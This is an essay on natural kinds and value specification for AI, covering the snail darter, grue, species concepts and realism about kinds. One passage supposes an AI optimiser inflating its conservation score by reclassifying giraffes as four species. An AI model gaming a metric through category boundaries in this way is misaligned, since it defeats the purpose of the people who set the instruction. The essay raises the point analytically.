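# Must AI Systems and Humans Divide the World into the Same Kinds?

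## What is a kind, and what does it have to do with stating values?

A kind is a grouping of things that share features. Dogs are a kind, and so are hurricanes, gold and married people. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether some of these groupings exist independently of people or whether people draw all of them to suit their purposes. The argument now has practical importance for artificial intelligence because people state their values in terms of kinds, such as when they want others to spare endangered species, respect persons, avoid harm and answer honestly. To get an AI system to pursue or respect such things, people have to convey them through formulas, examples, feedback, written principles or some other means. This is called value specification, and all of these methods rely on the system dividing up the world in roughly the way people do.

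An agent willing to obey the instruction "protect endangered species" may still not know what to do, because it cannot tell whether a species is dying out until it knows which animals belong to it. In 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unfamiliar small fish near the site of the partly built Tellico Dam and called it the snail darter. The fish received protection under the US Endangered Species Act in 1975, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act forbade the dam (Smithsonian magazine, *A Tiny, 'Endangered' Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s*). In January 2025, Ghezelayagh and colleagues (*Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*) concluded from the fish's anatomy and genes that it was never a species of its own, only a population of the stargazing darter, which has been in the scientific record since 1886.

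That study changed how the fish were grouped, and perhaps what the instruction requires, though the fish and people's goodwill towards them stayed the same. What the instruction requires also depends on whose grouping counts. In the U.S. Code, "species" includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, any distinct population segment whose members interbreed, so the snail darter could lose its standing among biologists and still qualify for legal protection. The legal definition of "endangered species", which the Center for Biological Diversity's *Endangered Species Act* reproduces, excludes insects that the government judges to be dangerous pests. That exclusion serves people and is not based on ancestry or breeding. Geneticists also have to choose a standard. As Legal Planet's *What is a species?* (2025) explains, the researchers judged the snail darter's distinctness against the differences among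 similar darters, which may or may not be the standard a society wants when it decides what to spend on conservation. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued the fish's case in court, complained that the researchers were "lumpers" rather than "splitters".

Splitting a kind also changes the instruction. In 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, assessed the giraffe as a single species and classed it as vulnerable, one of the list's threatened categories. Its specialists have since recognised four species, as Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* reported. Preliminary findings in the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* suggested that three of them may qualify as threatened. The fourth could therefore lose the threatened status it had as part of the single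 species, without any change in its numbers.

An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories it uses to describe the world. The geneticists and the drafters of the Act have ontologies that overlap almost everywhere, yet they can still disagree about a small fish. An AI system interprets the instruction using its own ontology.

### What makes a category useful

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as one whose boundaries follow the structure of nature rather than what people want or do. Zinc is a standard candidate, unlike a group made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Many everyday groupings are neither natural nor arbitrary. For example, "footwear under $100", from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, reflects a shopper's budget and not much about shoes. Philosophers disagree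 over whether any kinds are fully natural and whether there is one correct set of them.

Philosophers agree more readily that some categories are better than others for prediction. Goodman called such a category projectible, meaning that its observed members are a good guide to its unobserved ones. A chemist who has seen a few samples of gold dissolve in mercury can expect the next sample to dissolve too. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) contrasts "dog" with "round and green things". The second class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and biting into an apple does not help anyone predict what a tennis ball is like.

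Gold is projectible because its atomic structure, which nobody sees directly, explains its colour, softness and chemical behaviour together. In a statistical model, an unobserved quantity that explains what the agent observes is called a latent variable. Species membership works in much the same way. Biologists cannot see a darter's lineage, so they infer it from anatomy and DNA, then use it to predict features of fish they have not yet caught.

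A category can be projectible even if it depends on people. Marriage exists by convention, yet Khalidi points out that in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of incarceration. This matters for stating values because "harm", "honesty" and "person" may be more like "married" than like "gold". An agent with little interest in human affairs might then have no reason to form these categories, even if they are excellent for predicting human affairs.

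### Why no classifier can treat all categories alike

An agent cannot choose its categories from data alone; it has to start with preferences among them. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue" shows why. A thing is grue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but only the second implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be blue.

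The natural objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that the same objection can be made to "green". If "bleen" is defined by swapping the two colours in the definition of "grue", a speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention 2050 to explain what "green" means.

Nobody expects blue emeralds, so something other than the observations must rule them out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman's explanation was entrenchment: people have long used "green" successfully, which gives the word a standing that "grue" lacks. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine appealed to inborn standards of similarity that natural selection had shaped by trial and error. A system that learns from human text picks up the entrenched vocabulary, but no machine has the ancestry Quine had in mind. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), by John McCarthy,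 one of the founders of AI research, suggested that this was a problem for AI to evade rather than solve. That is easier when a programmer chooses the categories by hand. A neural network learns its own categories, which depend on its design, data and training procedure, whether or not anybody intended the result.

Satosi Watanabe reached a similar conclusion by counting. (In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a general theorem that covers the grue emerald as well.) Suppose that two things are alike to the extent that they have properties in common. Suppose also, so as not to prejudge which properties matter, that every possible grouping of the objects counts as a property. Given n objects there are 2^n groupings, because each object is either in a grouping or out of it. To count the groupings that contain two chosen objects, put both of them in and let each of the other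 n − 2 be in or out. That gives

2^(n−2)

groupings, and the answer is the same whichever two objects one chose.

Three birds are enough to see it. Let A and B be swans and C an ugly duckling. There are eight groupings, one of them empty, and the other seven fall out like this:

| Pair | Groupings with both birds | Groupings with only one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (two swans) | {A, B}, {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
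| A and C (swan and duckling) | {A, C}, {A, B, C} | {A}, {C}, {A, B}, {B, C} |
| B and C (swan and duckling) | {B, C}, {A, B, C} | {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C} |

Every pair shares two properties and differs in four. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* illustrates degree of resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the total number of shared and unshared properties, which here is 2/6, or one third. The result is the same for any number of objects, since each pair shares 2^(n−2) properties and differs in twice as many, so the duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other.

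Blumson calls this conclusion "barely believable" and asks which assumption should go. An obvious candidate is the assumption that any grouping at all is a property, but Blumson argues that a shorter list of properties is harder to draw up than it looks. The philosopher David Armstrong's list, for instance, has no negative or disjunctive properties ("not white", "red or square"). Blumson argues that this list leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Others have come close to accepting the conclusion. Blumson quotes the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call it hopeless to classify organisms by overall similarity because, if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike.

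Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Suppose the grouping {A, B} has a weight of three, perhaps because it is the grouping "swan", and every other grouping has a weight of one. The swans then resemble each other to degree 4/8, and each resembles the duckling to degree 2/8, which matches common sense. But if A and C hatched in the same farmyard, someone who cares more about farmyards than about swans could move the extra weight to {A, C}. A would then resemble the duckling twice as much as it resembles the other swan. The arithmetic works equally well with either weighting. The theorem therefore shows that a classifier must favour some categories to find some things more alike than others, but it leaves open whether the right weights depend on the world itself or only on the classifier's purposes.

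In a neural network, the favouring shows up in the representation, the vector of numbers that encodes an input. When the vectors for two photographs of fish are close together, the rest of the network tends to handle the photographs alike. Training determines how far apart a given difference between photographs pushes their vectors.

### Four claims about agreement

If every agent has to favour some categories, it matters whether different agents favour the same ones. The debate about this runs together at least four claims, each of which would give more help than the one before to a person trying to state values:

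1. Two agents make the same predictions.
2. One agent's concepts translate into the other's.
3. Both agents use the same categories by default.
4. Their categories still agree on new cases, and when one agent optimises hard for them.

Two models can predict equally well even if the kinds in one can't be translated into the kinds in the other. For example, two models might forecast next year's catch in a river equally well, one by tracking breeding populations and the other by fitting past catches to water temperature. Nothing in the temperature model corresponds to a breeding population, so an instruction about breeding populations couldn't be expressed in its terms.

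A translation doesn't guarantee shared defaults either. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" by referring to the date, but by default still generalises in terms of grue and so expects emeralds to be blue after 2050. The example also shows that the items on the list don't follow from one another by strict logic, since a grue speaker and a green speaker can translate every word and still predict different things. To specify values for a system whose defaults differ from ours, somebody has to find the translation and make the system use it, whereas with shared defaults an instruction in ordinary words would mostly be enough.

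Shared defaults can also fail when something new comes along. Biologists had a workable category of snail darter for about forty years. Then in 2015 Jeffrey Simmons, a former biologist with the dam's builder, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was wading through creeks near the border of Mississippi and Alabama and thought he saw a snail darter far from where any should have been. That sighting led to the study that concluded the snail darter was not a separate species. Simmons found this hard case by accident, but an agent that optimises for a category may go looking for hard cases. If its score is the number of species it keeps alive, it can easily raise the score by counting giraffes as four species instead of one. Leaving a very capable system to carry out an instruction on its own therefore requires an agreement about categories that holds even when the system has an incentive to exploit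 hard cases.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the claims below it on the list. The next sections test the claims against philosophy, biology, mathematics and measurements of neural networks.

### Having a category and caring about it

All four claims concern how an agent sorts and predicts things, but an agent can do this very well without caring about the things it sorts. In 1979, the snail darter's opponents in Congress did not dispute that it was a fish in danger of extinction. They wanted the Tellico Dam more than they wanted to protect the fish, which Representative John Duncan Sr. called a "worthless, unsightly, minute, inedible minnow". Congress attached an exemption for the dam to a spending bill, and the dam opened within months.

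Some people who defended the snail darter also used the category "endangered species" for their own purposes. Local farmers, environmentalists and the Cherokee, whose land and ancestral sites the reservoir would flood, had been looking for a way to stop the dam before anyone knew of the fish. "Here's a little fish that might save your farm," Etnier reportedly told one local. Someone could use the term "endangered species" accurately while thinking mainly of saving the farm.

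The same separation applies to an AI system. If it can say which populations are endangered, and why biologists disagree about the doubtful ones, that is good evidence that it has the category or something that translates into it, but not that it will protect those populations. If it lacks the category, training can attach concern only to a stand-in that happens to pick out the same animals for now.

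## Does the world have one correct set of kinds?

If the world were already sorted into one correct set of kinds, an AI system might arrive at human categories just by studying it carefully. Realists about kinds think the world has at least some of this sorting, but they disagree about how much and about whether it all fits into a single system. Some versions of realism could help a person trying to state values a lot, while others could offer almost no help.

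### The case from chemistry

The idea that the world has one correct set of kinds seems most plausible in chemistry. An element's atomic number is the number of protons in each of its atoms. Chlorine has seventeen and argon has eighteen. No atom has a number in between, so chemists don't have to decide where to draw the line between the two elements. Atomic number also explains much of an element's behavior, because it sets the charge of the nucleus, which governs how the electrons arrange themselves and therefore how the element reacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nineteenth-century chemists could tell elements apart without knowing what we now know about nuclei. They seem to have been tracking a difference that existed whether or not anyone could describe it.

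The philosopher Brian Ellis thought that the whole material world was like this, "fundamentally structured into natural kinds". The University of St Andrews' *Ellis The philosophy of nature Handout 2* (2016) lists conditions that Ellis took chemical kinds to meet. The differences between them do not depend on anyone's point of view, no kind shades gradually into another, the distinguishing features are internal to the substances, and the kinds fall into hierarchies. Ellis was an essentialist, so he held that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that every member must have and nothing else can. For gold, this would be having 79 protons. Ellis also used essences to explain the laws of nature. On this view, things behave as they do because of the kinds they belong to, so the laws could not have been different.

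Essentialism owes much of its popularity to arguments about words that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam published in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is made of another molecule, "XYZ", instead of H2O. Most people who hear the story feel that this liquid is not water. Kripke argued that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would say that gold had never been yellow, not that gold had never existed. On this account, "gold" and "water" refer to whatever underlies the samples people have been pointing at, and a speaker can use the words correctly without knowing what that is. If the words in which people state their values worked the same way, a teacher could point at some examples, and whatever underlies those examples would determine what else the word applies to.

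Nathan Salmon found a gap in the argument. Suppose that "water" means the same substance as the liquid in this glass, and that the liquid in this glass is H2O. Unless being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, it doesn't follow that all water must be H2O. That extra premise is itself an essentialist claim, and a theory of how words refer cannot supply it. Mumford (2005), in *Kinds, essences, powers*, concluded that the remaining reason to accept essences was the benefits Ellis claimed for them, and questioned whether those benefits were real. Essentialists can answer that Kripke's examples are persuasive even without a theory of reference.

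Isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons, show how much the missing premise matters. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons and are almost identical chemically, but only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Someone who points at a lump of uranium and says "that stuff" has not settled whether a lump without any uranium-235 would be the same stuff. A chemist would say it was, but a weapons inspector might not. Isotopes also suggest a rival way of sorting atoms, by mass number (the total of protons and neutrons) instead of atomic number (the number of protons). When a neutron in an atom of neptunium-239 turns into a proton, the atom becomes plutonium-239. Sorting by atomic number groups neptunium-239 with neptunium-237, while sorting by mass number groups it with plutonium-239. Neither classification is a finer version of the other, because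 each groups together atoms that the other separates.

Essentialists will say that atomic number is the correct way to sort elements because it explains chemical behaviour, which it does. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, quotes a similar defence by the philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry. Hendry argues that nuclear charge was a real property before any chemist knew of it, and that it determines the behaviour chemists set out to understand. But he also allows that nature may contain other patterns, which would interest other communities of scientists. The defence works once someone has chosen chemical behaviour as the thing to explain. Mellor (1977), in *Natural kinds*, argued more bluntly that the properties essentialists pick as essences either vary among the members of a kind or owe their special status mostly to our theories.

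Ellis requires kinds to form hierarchies, so two kinds may overlap only if one contains the other. This rule faces apparent counterexamples even in chemistry. At room temperature tin has a metallic form and a non-metallic one, so "tin" and "metal" overlap without either containing the other. Alcohols and benzene compounds overlap in the same way, since benzyl alcohol undergoes the characteristic reactions of both. One can save the rule by denying that metals are a natural kind, but "metal" is one of the most projectible categories. Outside chemistry, Ellis's list of kinds is very short. It excludes biological species, because one gradually changes into another as it evolves. An AI system could therefore find every kind that Ellis recognised and still lack the category "giraffe".

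### Better and worse vocabularies

David Lewis ranked categories by how natural they are. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted the ugly duckling argument's premise that every possible grouping of things corresponds to a property, but he held that only a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share one are genuinely alike, physicists try to discover them, and there are just enough of them to describe the world completely without repetition. Mass and charge are the usual candidates. The shorter a property's definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the more natural it is. "Green" would need a long definition, and "grue" would need a longer one because of the clause about dates. Lewis also used naturalness to explain why our word "green" means green rather than grue. He held that when two interpretations fit everything speakers have said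 equally well, the more natural one is correct.

Theodore Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) extends the idea from properties to every part of a description, including logical words such as "there is". Sider imagines a universe full of fluid, half of it red and half blue, whose inhabitants ignore the boundary between the colours. They divide their universe along a different plane and have words for the regions on either side. Everything they say may be true, but Sider thinks they are missing something, because their words do not match the structure of their world.

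This comes closer than anything else in the debate to a privileged ontology, but it has trouble with the middle-sized things that people care about. "Has a mass of one kilogram" can be defined in a few words of physics, but it reveals almost nothing else about an object. "Giraffe" would need an extremely long definition in terms of mass and charge, yet it supports thousands of predictions. Ranking properties by length of definition therefore puts the less informative one first. Jonathan Schaffer's *Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties* (2004) defends the view that natural properties come from every level of science, not only from physics. On that view "giraffe" can count as natural, but the list of natural properties is no longer economical, since biology redescribes much of what physics has already described. This makes it much less clear that every good description has to use the same vocabulary.

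### Properties that keep company

Richard Boyd started from biology, where essences are hard to find. No gene sequence is common to all fruit flies of one species and absent from all other flies. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Boyd proposed that a kind can be a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps bringing them together. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia, is certain beard worms that live at vents on the ocean floor, have no digestive system and depend on bacteria inside them. A worm that lacks something the bacteria need will die before it can pass on the defect, so the species keeps its characteristic features even though odd worms occasionally appear.

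Boyd accepted that kinds can have borderline cases. New species split off from old ones gradually, so some populations must fall in between, and a definition that excluded them would hide how evolution works. Ellis denied that species are natural kinds because their boundaries are vague, but Boyd thought that an accurate category for a part of the world without sharp boundaries would be vague too.

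This rests on Boyd's accommodation thesis, which holds that people who want to predict and explain things must fit their categories to the causal structure of the world. How closely the categories must fit depends on what they are used for. Convention can settle little about what counts as a gene, but people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like. Being legally married in New York State is somewhere in between, since it depends on consent, which psychologists can study, but also on who counts as properly ordained clergy. In later work, which Magnus quotes, Boyd made naturalness relative to a discipline. For example, classifying a chemical as a sodium salt is useful only in combination with the rest of chemistry.

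Boyd was answering Ian Hacking, who doubted that social categories could be natural kinds because people change when others classify them. A diagnosis can change how a patient behaves, and the new behaviour can lead doctors to revise the diagnosis. Boyd agreed that this happens but argued that it happens through ordinary causes. Historians, for example, do not change what people did centuries ago by adopting a new classification. If Boyd is right, "harm" and "honesty" could be real kinds even though honesty would not exist without people.

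The mechanism is the weak part of the theory. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, points out that the processes maintaining liver cells in one person are not the very same ones that maintain them in another. To say that both people have the same kind of cell, a follower of Boyd has to say that the processes are of the same kind, but sameness of kind is what the theory was supposed to explain. Some clusters also seem to have no mechanism. Every up quark, for example, has the same charge and spin, perhaps simply as a matter of basic law.

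Slater therefore drops the mechanism and keeps the stability that it was meant to provide. Suppose that Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim form a clique. Anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can bet that Sarah and Tim are there too, though the whole group may leave at any moment. A kind is a cluster of properties that behaves like the clique. More exactly, call the whole cluster φ, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be parts of it, each containing some of the properties. The cluster is stable if, for many of its parts φᵢ and for every relevant supposition p,

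p □→ (φᵢ ⇒ φ)

This means that if p had been the case, a thing with the properties in φᵢ would still probably have had the cluster φ. Slater also requires this to hold when one supposition is made on top of another. The suppositions must be compatible with the laws of nature and matter to the field. An ecologist needs to know whether the members of a species would still resemble one another if a predator became rarer, but can usually ignore what would have happened if their remote ancestors had evolved differently. A species that natural selection is slowly splitting may therefore be a good kind for conservation but a poor one for studying the next million years.

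On Slater's account, our interests decide which suppositions to try, but whether the cluster survives them is a fact. Kinds are therefore not a matter of choice, since we cannot "define nature's joints into existence". Slater is also unsure that a theory of kinds needs to be realist, as long as it allows that people can classify things badly.

Relying on a stable cluster without knowing its cause can be dangerous, though. Magnus (2023), in *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds*, describes how the British navy learned to prevent scurvy and then lost the knowledge. In 1747 James Lind tried six treatments on twelve men, two to each, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons did best. From 1795 the navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemon juice. In 1860 it switched to West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C, and the way it prepared and stored the juice removed most of that.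 This did little harm at first, because ships had become fast enough to carry fresh food. But Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expeditions of 1901–4 and 1910–12 suffered badly from scurvy, when most doctors blamed spoiled food. "Citrus" had been a useful category, but it failed in new conditions, and nobody could see why without the idea of a missing nutrient. Slater can say that the cluster was never stable enough for polar exploration, but the navy could not have known that in advance without understanding the cause.

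### Kinds that an inquiry cannot do without

For Magnus, a category is a natural kind for a domain if inquirers who use it can predict and explain things in that domain, and could not do so with any set of categories that left it out. The second condition rules out unnecessary categories. Adding "unicorn" to a successful zoology leaves it just as successful, but zoologists can succeed without the category. The condition also rules out categories in domains where success comes too easily. A great many ways of dividing up the options for an afternoon in San Diego lead to a satisfying afternoon, so none of the divisions is a natural kind.

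Taken strictly, this would leave very few kinds, since more than one set of categories usually allows some success. Magnus therefore lets naturalness come in degrees, according to how much an inquiry suffers without the category. Neighbouring sciences narrow the choice further. Molecular biologists, for example, cannot sort molecules however they please, because their categories have to fit with those of chemists. But Magnus accepts that sciences with different concerns may need different kinds. Biologists studying life on Earth can assume that it is based on carbon, but those looking for life on other planets cannot, so "life" may stand for several related kinds.

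Vitamin C is an odd sort of natural kind. It passes the test because students of human nutrition cannot make sense of scurvy without it. Yet most animals that need ascorbic acid make their own, and only a few, including primates, guinea pigs and fruit-eating bats, have to get it from food. The molecule is a vitamin only in relation to animals that have to eat it, and Magnus notes that vitamin C is not a natural kind for astrophysics even if the same molecule forms around a lifeless star. The category depends on human bodies but is not merely a convention, since adopting a different convention would not have prevented scurvy among Scott's men.

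### Real kinds for cooks and carpenters

John Dupré goes further, arguing that there are countless ways of sorting things, each of which serves some interest, and that many of them are equally real. He calls this view promiscuous realism. Florists call calla lilies and canna lilies lilies, though neither belongs to the botanical genus *Lilium*. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks don't think of onions as lilies. Carpenters use the name "cedar" for the wood of several trees that are not closely related. In each case the everyday category is based on real resemblances, and Dupré sees no reason to rank it below the botanist's. He takes the same view of the rival definitions of species within biology.

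Critics say promiscuous realism amounts to giving up on kinds. Magnus quotes Mumford's remark that Dupré is "so promiscuous about natural kinds as to practically deny them", and the philosopher George Reisch's charge that the view would put creationism on a level with evolutionary biology. Whether these criticisms are fair depends on whether any categories fail to count as kinds. Creationist categories fail because they do not help anyone predict or explain what organisms are like, however much someone may care about them. "Things in my pocket" also fails. Something in that class is probably small and portable, but "small portable things" supports the same prediction without mentioning the pocket.

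Ludwig (2017), in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, retells an example that Magnus took from the cookery writer Alton Brown. Brown groups muffins with pancakes and waffles because the air bubbles in all of them come from baking soda reacting with acid. He groups scones with pie crusts, where the bubbles come from small bits of solid fat that melt in the oven. These categories help a baker predict which recipes would suffer if the baking soda ran out, which sorting by shape would not.

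So promiscuous realism is not trivial. Many categories fail to count as kinds because of how the world is. But the view offers no hope of a short list of kinds. Magnus sets no conditions on what can count as a domain, and each new thing that somebody wants to predict may add new kinds. This is a problem for a metaphysician who wanted an inventory of reality, and a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that a machine would have to settle on the same list as people.

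### Is the phrase "natural kind" worth keeping?

There are so many accounts of natural kinds that some philosophers would rather give up the phrase. Nelson Goodman preferred "relevant kinds", because "natural" suggests that categories have absolute priority, when people have often inherited them or devised them for a purpose. Ingo Brigandt just says "kinds", because he thinks "natural" obscures the human aims involved. Magnus replies that without an adjective like "natural" we lose the difference between categories we could drop and categories we cannot. A tablet can be both vitamin C and shaped like a cartoon character, but it prevents scurvy only because it is vitamin C.

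Hacking complained that the natural-kinds tradition had collapsed into a "scholastic twilight" of technical definitions because philosophers use "natural kinds" for whichever classifications they most admire. Ludwig agrees, and uses soil as one example. Maya farmers in Yucatán distinguish *Chichlu'um*, where they mainly grow chillies and sweet potatoes, from *Ch'och'ol*, which they use for a rotation of maize, beans and pumpkins. The World Reference Base, an international soil classification, puts both in the same class. The farmers' categories are not arbitrary, because they follow gravel, colour and drainage.

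The soil categories may well pass Magnus's test for farming in Yucatán, and they look like stable clusters in Slater's sense. They do badly by the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall's standard, under which a category should serve inquirers with a wide range of aims. Ludwig thinks that someone who knows all this would learn nothing more by asking whether the soils are really natural kinds. Stijn Conix and Pei-Shan Chi have defended the phrase "natural kind" as a useful label for research into classifications that are not arbitrary. That seems harmless, but Ludwig's advice is the better guide when the classifier might not be human. A category can be stable and indispensable to the people who use it even if a soil scientist in Norway never needs it.

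### What a non-human classifier would share with people

Most of these are theories of how human beings classify, so their consequences for other classifiers are a matter of inference. Roughly, they come out like this:

| View | What a capable non-human classifier should share with people | Where it could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis | Elements, compounds and other kinds with essences | Species and social categories |
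| Lewis and Sider | The basic terms of physics, if it wants to describe the world's structure | Everyday categories, which are natural only to a low degree |
| Boyd | Categories that fit the causes it has to predict or explain, including social ones | Conventional categories such as "fish fork" |
| Slater | Clusters that are stable under the suppositions that matter to its work | Clusters that are stable only for human purposes or over human timescales |
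| Magnus | Categories without which it could not succeed in a domain that people also study | Categories from domains it has no reason to study |
| Dupré | Whatever suits the interests it has in common with people | Almost anything else |

Ellis, Lewis and Sider come closest to offering a fixed list of kinds, but even their lists would not give a machine much of what people value. Sider's example of a fluid universe also shows that the correct vocabulary need not be the one that agents use. The inhabitants of that universe miss the boundary between red and blue, yet what they say is true, and nothing in the example implies that they do badly as a result. To show that every capable agent would arrive at the correct vocabulary, Sider would need a further argument that agents who miss it eventually do worse.

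Realism need not lead to a single ontology, even though there is only one world. Putnam described a form of realism on which the world has exactly one true and complete description. But Boyd, as Magnus reports, saw no reason for a realist to assume that the world is simple enough for any description to record everything about it. Magnus suspects that there are more real divisions than even a sophisticated future science could capture. Their number does not make them any less real, since, as Hendry says, if nature contains many divisions, it cannot be true that it contains none.

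Fifty objects allow 2^50 groupings, which is about a thousand trillion. Suppose that only one in a million of these matched real divisions in the world. More than a billion real groupings would remain. No agent could use them all, so even an agent that used only real groupings would have to choose among them, and two agents could both choose well and have hardly any in common.

Agents are more likely to choose the same categories when they have to predict the same things, and even then only where a category has no good substitute. A machine does not eat, so its own upkeep would not teach it the category "vitamin". But if its job were to provision a ship for the Antarctic, it would need that category to choose food that prevents scurvy.

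## What do disputes over species show?

Even if the world contains far more real divisions than anyone could use, people who study the same part of it with the same methods might still settle on the same ones. Species are a good test of this. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify organisms, can examine the same specimens, read the same DNA and accept the same theory of evolution. If they still divide the organisms into different species, the reason can't simply be that some of them lack the facts. An AI system with all the facts would then also have to choose how to divide them.

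### Counting egrets and oaks

The great egret is a tall white heron that lives on every continent except Antarctica. On 20 October 2026 it became two species in North American classification. The American Ornithological Society's *Split Decisions, With a First for Guatemala* (2026) announced that the birds of the Americas were now the American egret, *Ardea egretta*, while the Old World birds kept the scientific name *Ardea alba*. On the same day AviList, a checklist of all the world's birds, published a new edition that still listed the great egret as one species.

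Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026), a guide for birdwatchers, explains that in the breeding season an Old World egret's bill turns completely black, while an American egret's stays yellow on the lower half. In flight, the American birds croak and the Old World birds rattle. Whether these differences make them two species depends on the definition of a species, and biologists have proposed dozens.

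Under the biological species concept, which Ernst Mayr made famous in the 1940s, a species is a group of populations whose members breed with one another, or could, but not with outsiders. The two kinds of egret mostly live an ocean apart, so nobody can see whether they would pair up. Taxonomists have to guess from the birds' courtship signals, which helps explain why the American society based the split mainly on voice, plumes and breeding colours. The definition doesn't apply to bacteria and other organisms that never mate.

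The most common version of the phylogenetic species concept defines a species as the smallest group of organisms that share an ancestry and have some inherited feature that reliably distinguishes them from all others. This avoids guesses about mating. The American egrets seem to meet the definition. The Asian egrets might too, though the three ornithologists who proposed the split disagreed about them. Nobody has sampled the DNA of the African egrets.

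Under the ecological species concept, a species is a lineage with its own niche, or way of getting food, space and other resources. Great egrets stalk fish in shallow water on both sides of the Atlantic, which suggests they are a single species. But Leigh Van Valen, who proposed the concept in 1976, also required a species to evolve separately from lineages outside its range. By that definition, the American birds might count as a separate species.

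Van Valen was thinking of oaks. Bur oaks and swamp white oaks interbreed where they meet, and Van Valen suspected that a bur oak in Quebec exchanges more genes with the swamp white oaks nearby than with bur oaks in Texas. Yet the two remain recognisably different trees that do best in different conditions. Roughly, the counts come out like this:

| Concept | Great egrets | Bur oak and swamp white oak |
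|---|---|---|
| Biological | One or two, depending on how one reads the courtship signals | One, if one applies the definition strictly |
| Phylogenetic | At least two | Two, if some inherited feature reliably separates them |
| Ecological (by niche alone) | One | Two |

A biologist who classified by niche could therefore count the egrets as one species and the oaks as separate species, while one who classified by interbreeding could do the reverse. Neither classification is a finer version of the other, so the two biologists disagree about more than how much detail to record. But they could easily understand each other. For example, the American society's two egret species together make up exactly the one species that AviList recognizes.

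### How far the totals move

The choice of definition affects more than a few hard-to-classify birds. In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic concept and another concept. Biologists counted 48% more species under the phylogenetic concept, and those species had smaller populations and ranges. Biologists may be more likely to reclassify a group when they expect the result to change, so the increase for a randomly chosen group could be smaller.

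Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, avoided that problem by sampling. They took 200 species from a list of 9,159 that earlier taxonomists had recognised under the biological concept, mostly from anatomy, and counted the distinguishable, separately evolving groups within each. Scaling up to the whole list gave about 18,000 species, nearly twice as many. The increase came from applying a different definition of species to birds that were already known. They attributed the lower number to a tradition among ornithologists that most other taxonomists do not share.

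The encyclopedia article *Species, concept of* warns that species counts from the same data could differ by a factor of ten or more. That is much larger than the difference in either of these comparisons, but even a factor of two makes it hard to say how many species a forest has lost. Biologists use the term taxonomic inflation for a rise in the total that comes from a changed definition rather than from new discoveries.

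### The same evidence, different verdicts

Taxonomists hold different definitions of species, which might explain why they disagree. Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Quantifying the use of species concepts*, surveyed researchers and found that two picked at random would most likely disagree about the nature of species. Experience made no difference, but people with similar training who worked on the same organism were less likely to disagree. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared training and study organisms. Stankowski and Ravinet did not think the variety of views was a problem.

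A survey like this records what researchers say about species in general, but it can't show whether their definitions affect how they classify a particular organism. To find out, Conix, Cuypers and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa*, gave taxonomists short abstracts that proposed an invented plant, frog and flatworm as new species. The evidence for each was deliberately borderline. Each abstract had several versions that differed in one piece of information, and each taxonomist read one version of each abstract. The researchers kept 447 respondents after removing hasty and incomplete responses and people who were not taxonomists.

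On average 28% of respondents took the minority side, and the share ranged from about 18% to 46% depending on the abstract. If 28% of a group says no and the rest says yes, the chance that two members picked at random disagree is

2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40

The minority share on a yes-or-no question can be at most 0.50, so these taxonomists disagreed fairly often, but less than Conix and colleagues had predicted. The researchers had decided in advance to call disagreement strong only if the minority share was very likely above 0.25, and only four of the ten versions met that standard.

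The flatworm case tested the definitions most directly. Some respondents read that the flatworm exchanged genes with its neighbours, and others read that it did not. This should matter a great deal to supporters of the biological concept, who define a species as a group that doesn't breed with outsiders, but it mattered no more to them than to anyone else. The researchers estimated from their model that 63% of these supporters would accept the flatworm as a species despite the gene exchange. People who held the same concept disagreed about as much as people who held different ones.

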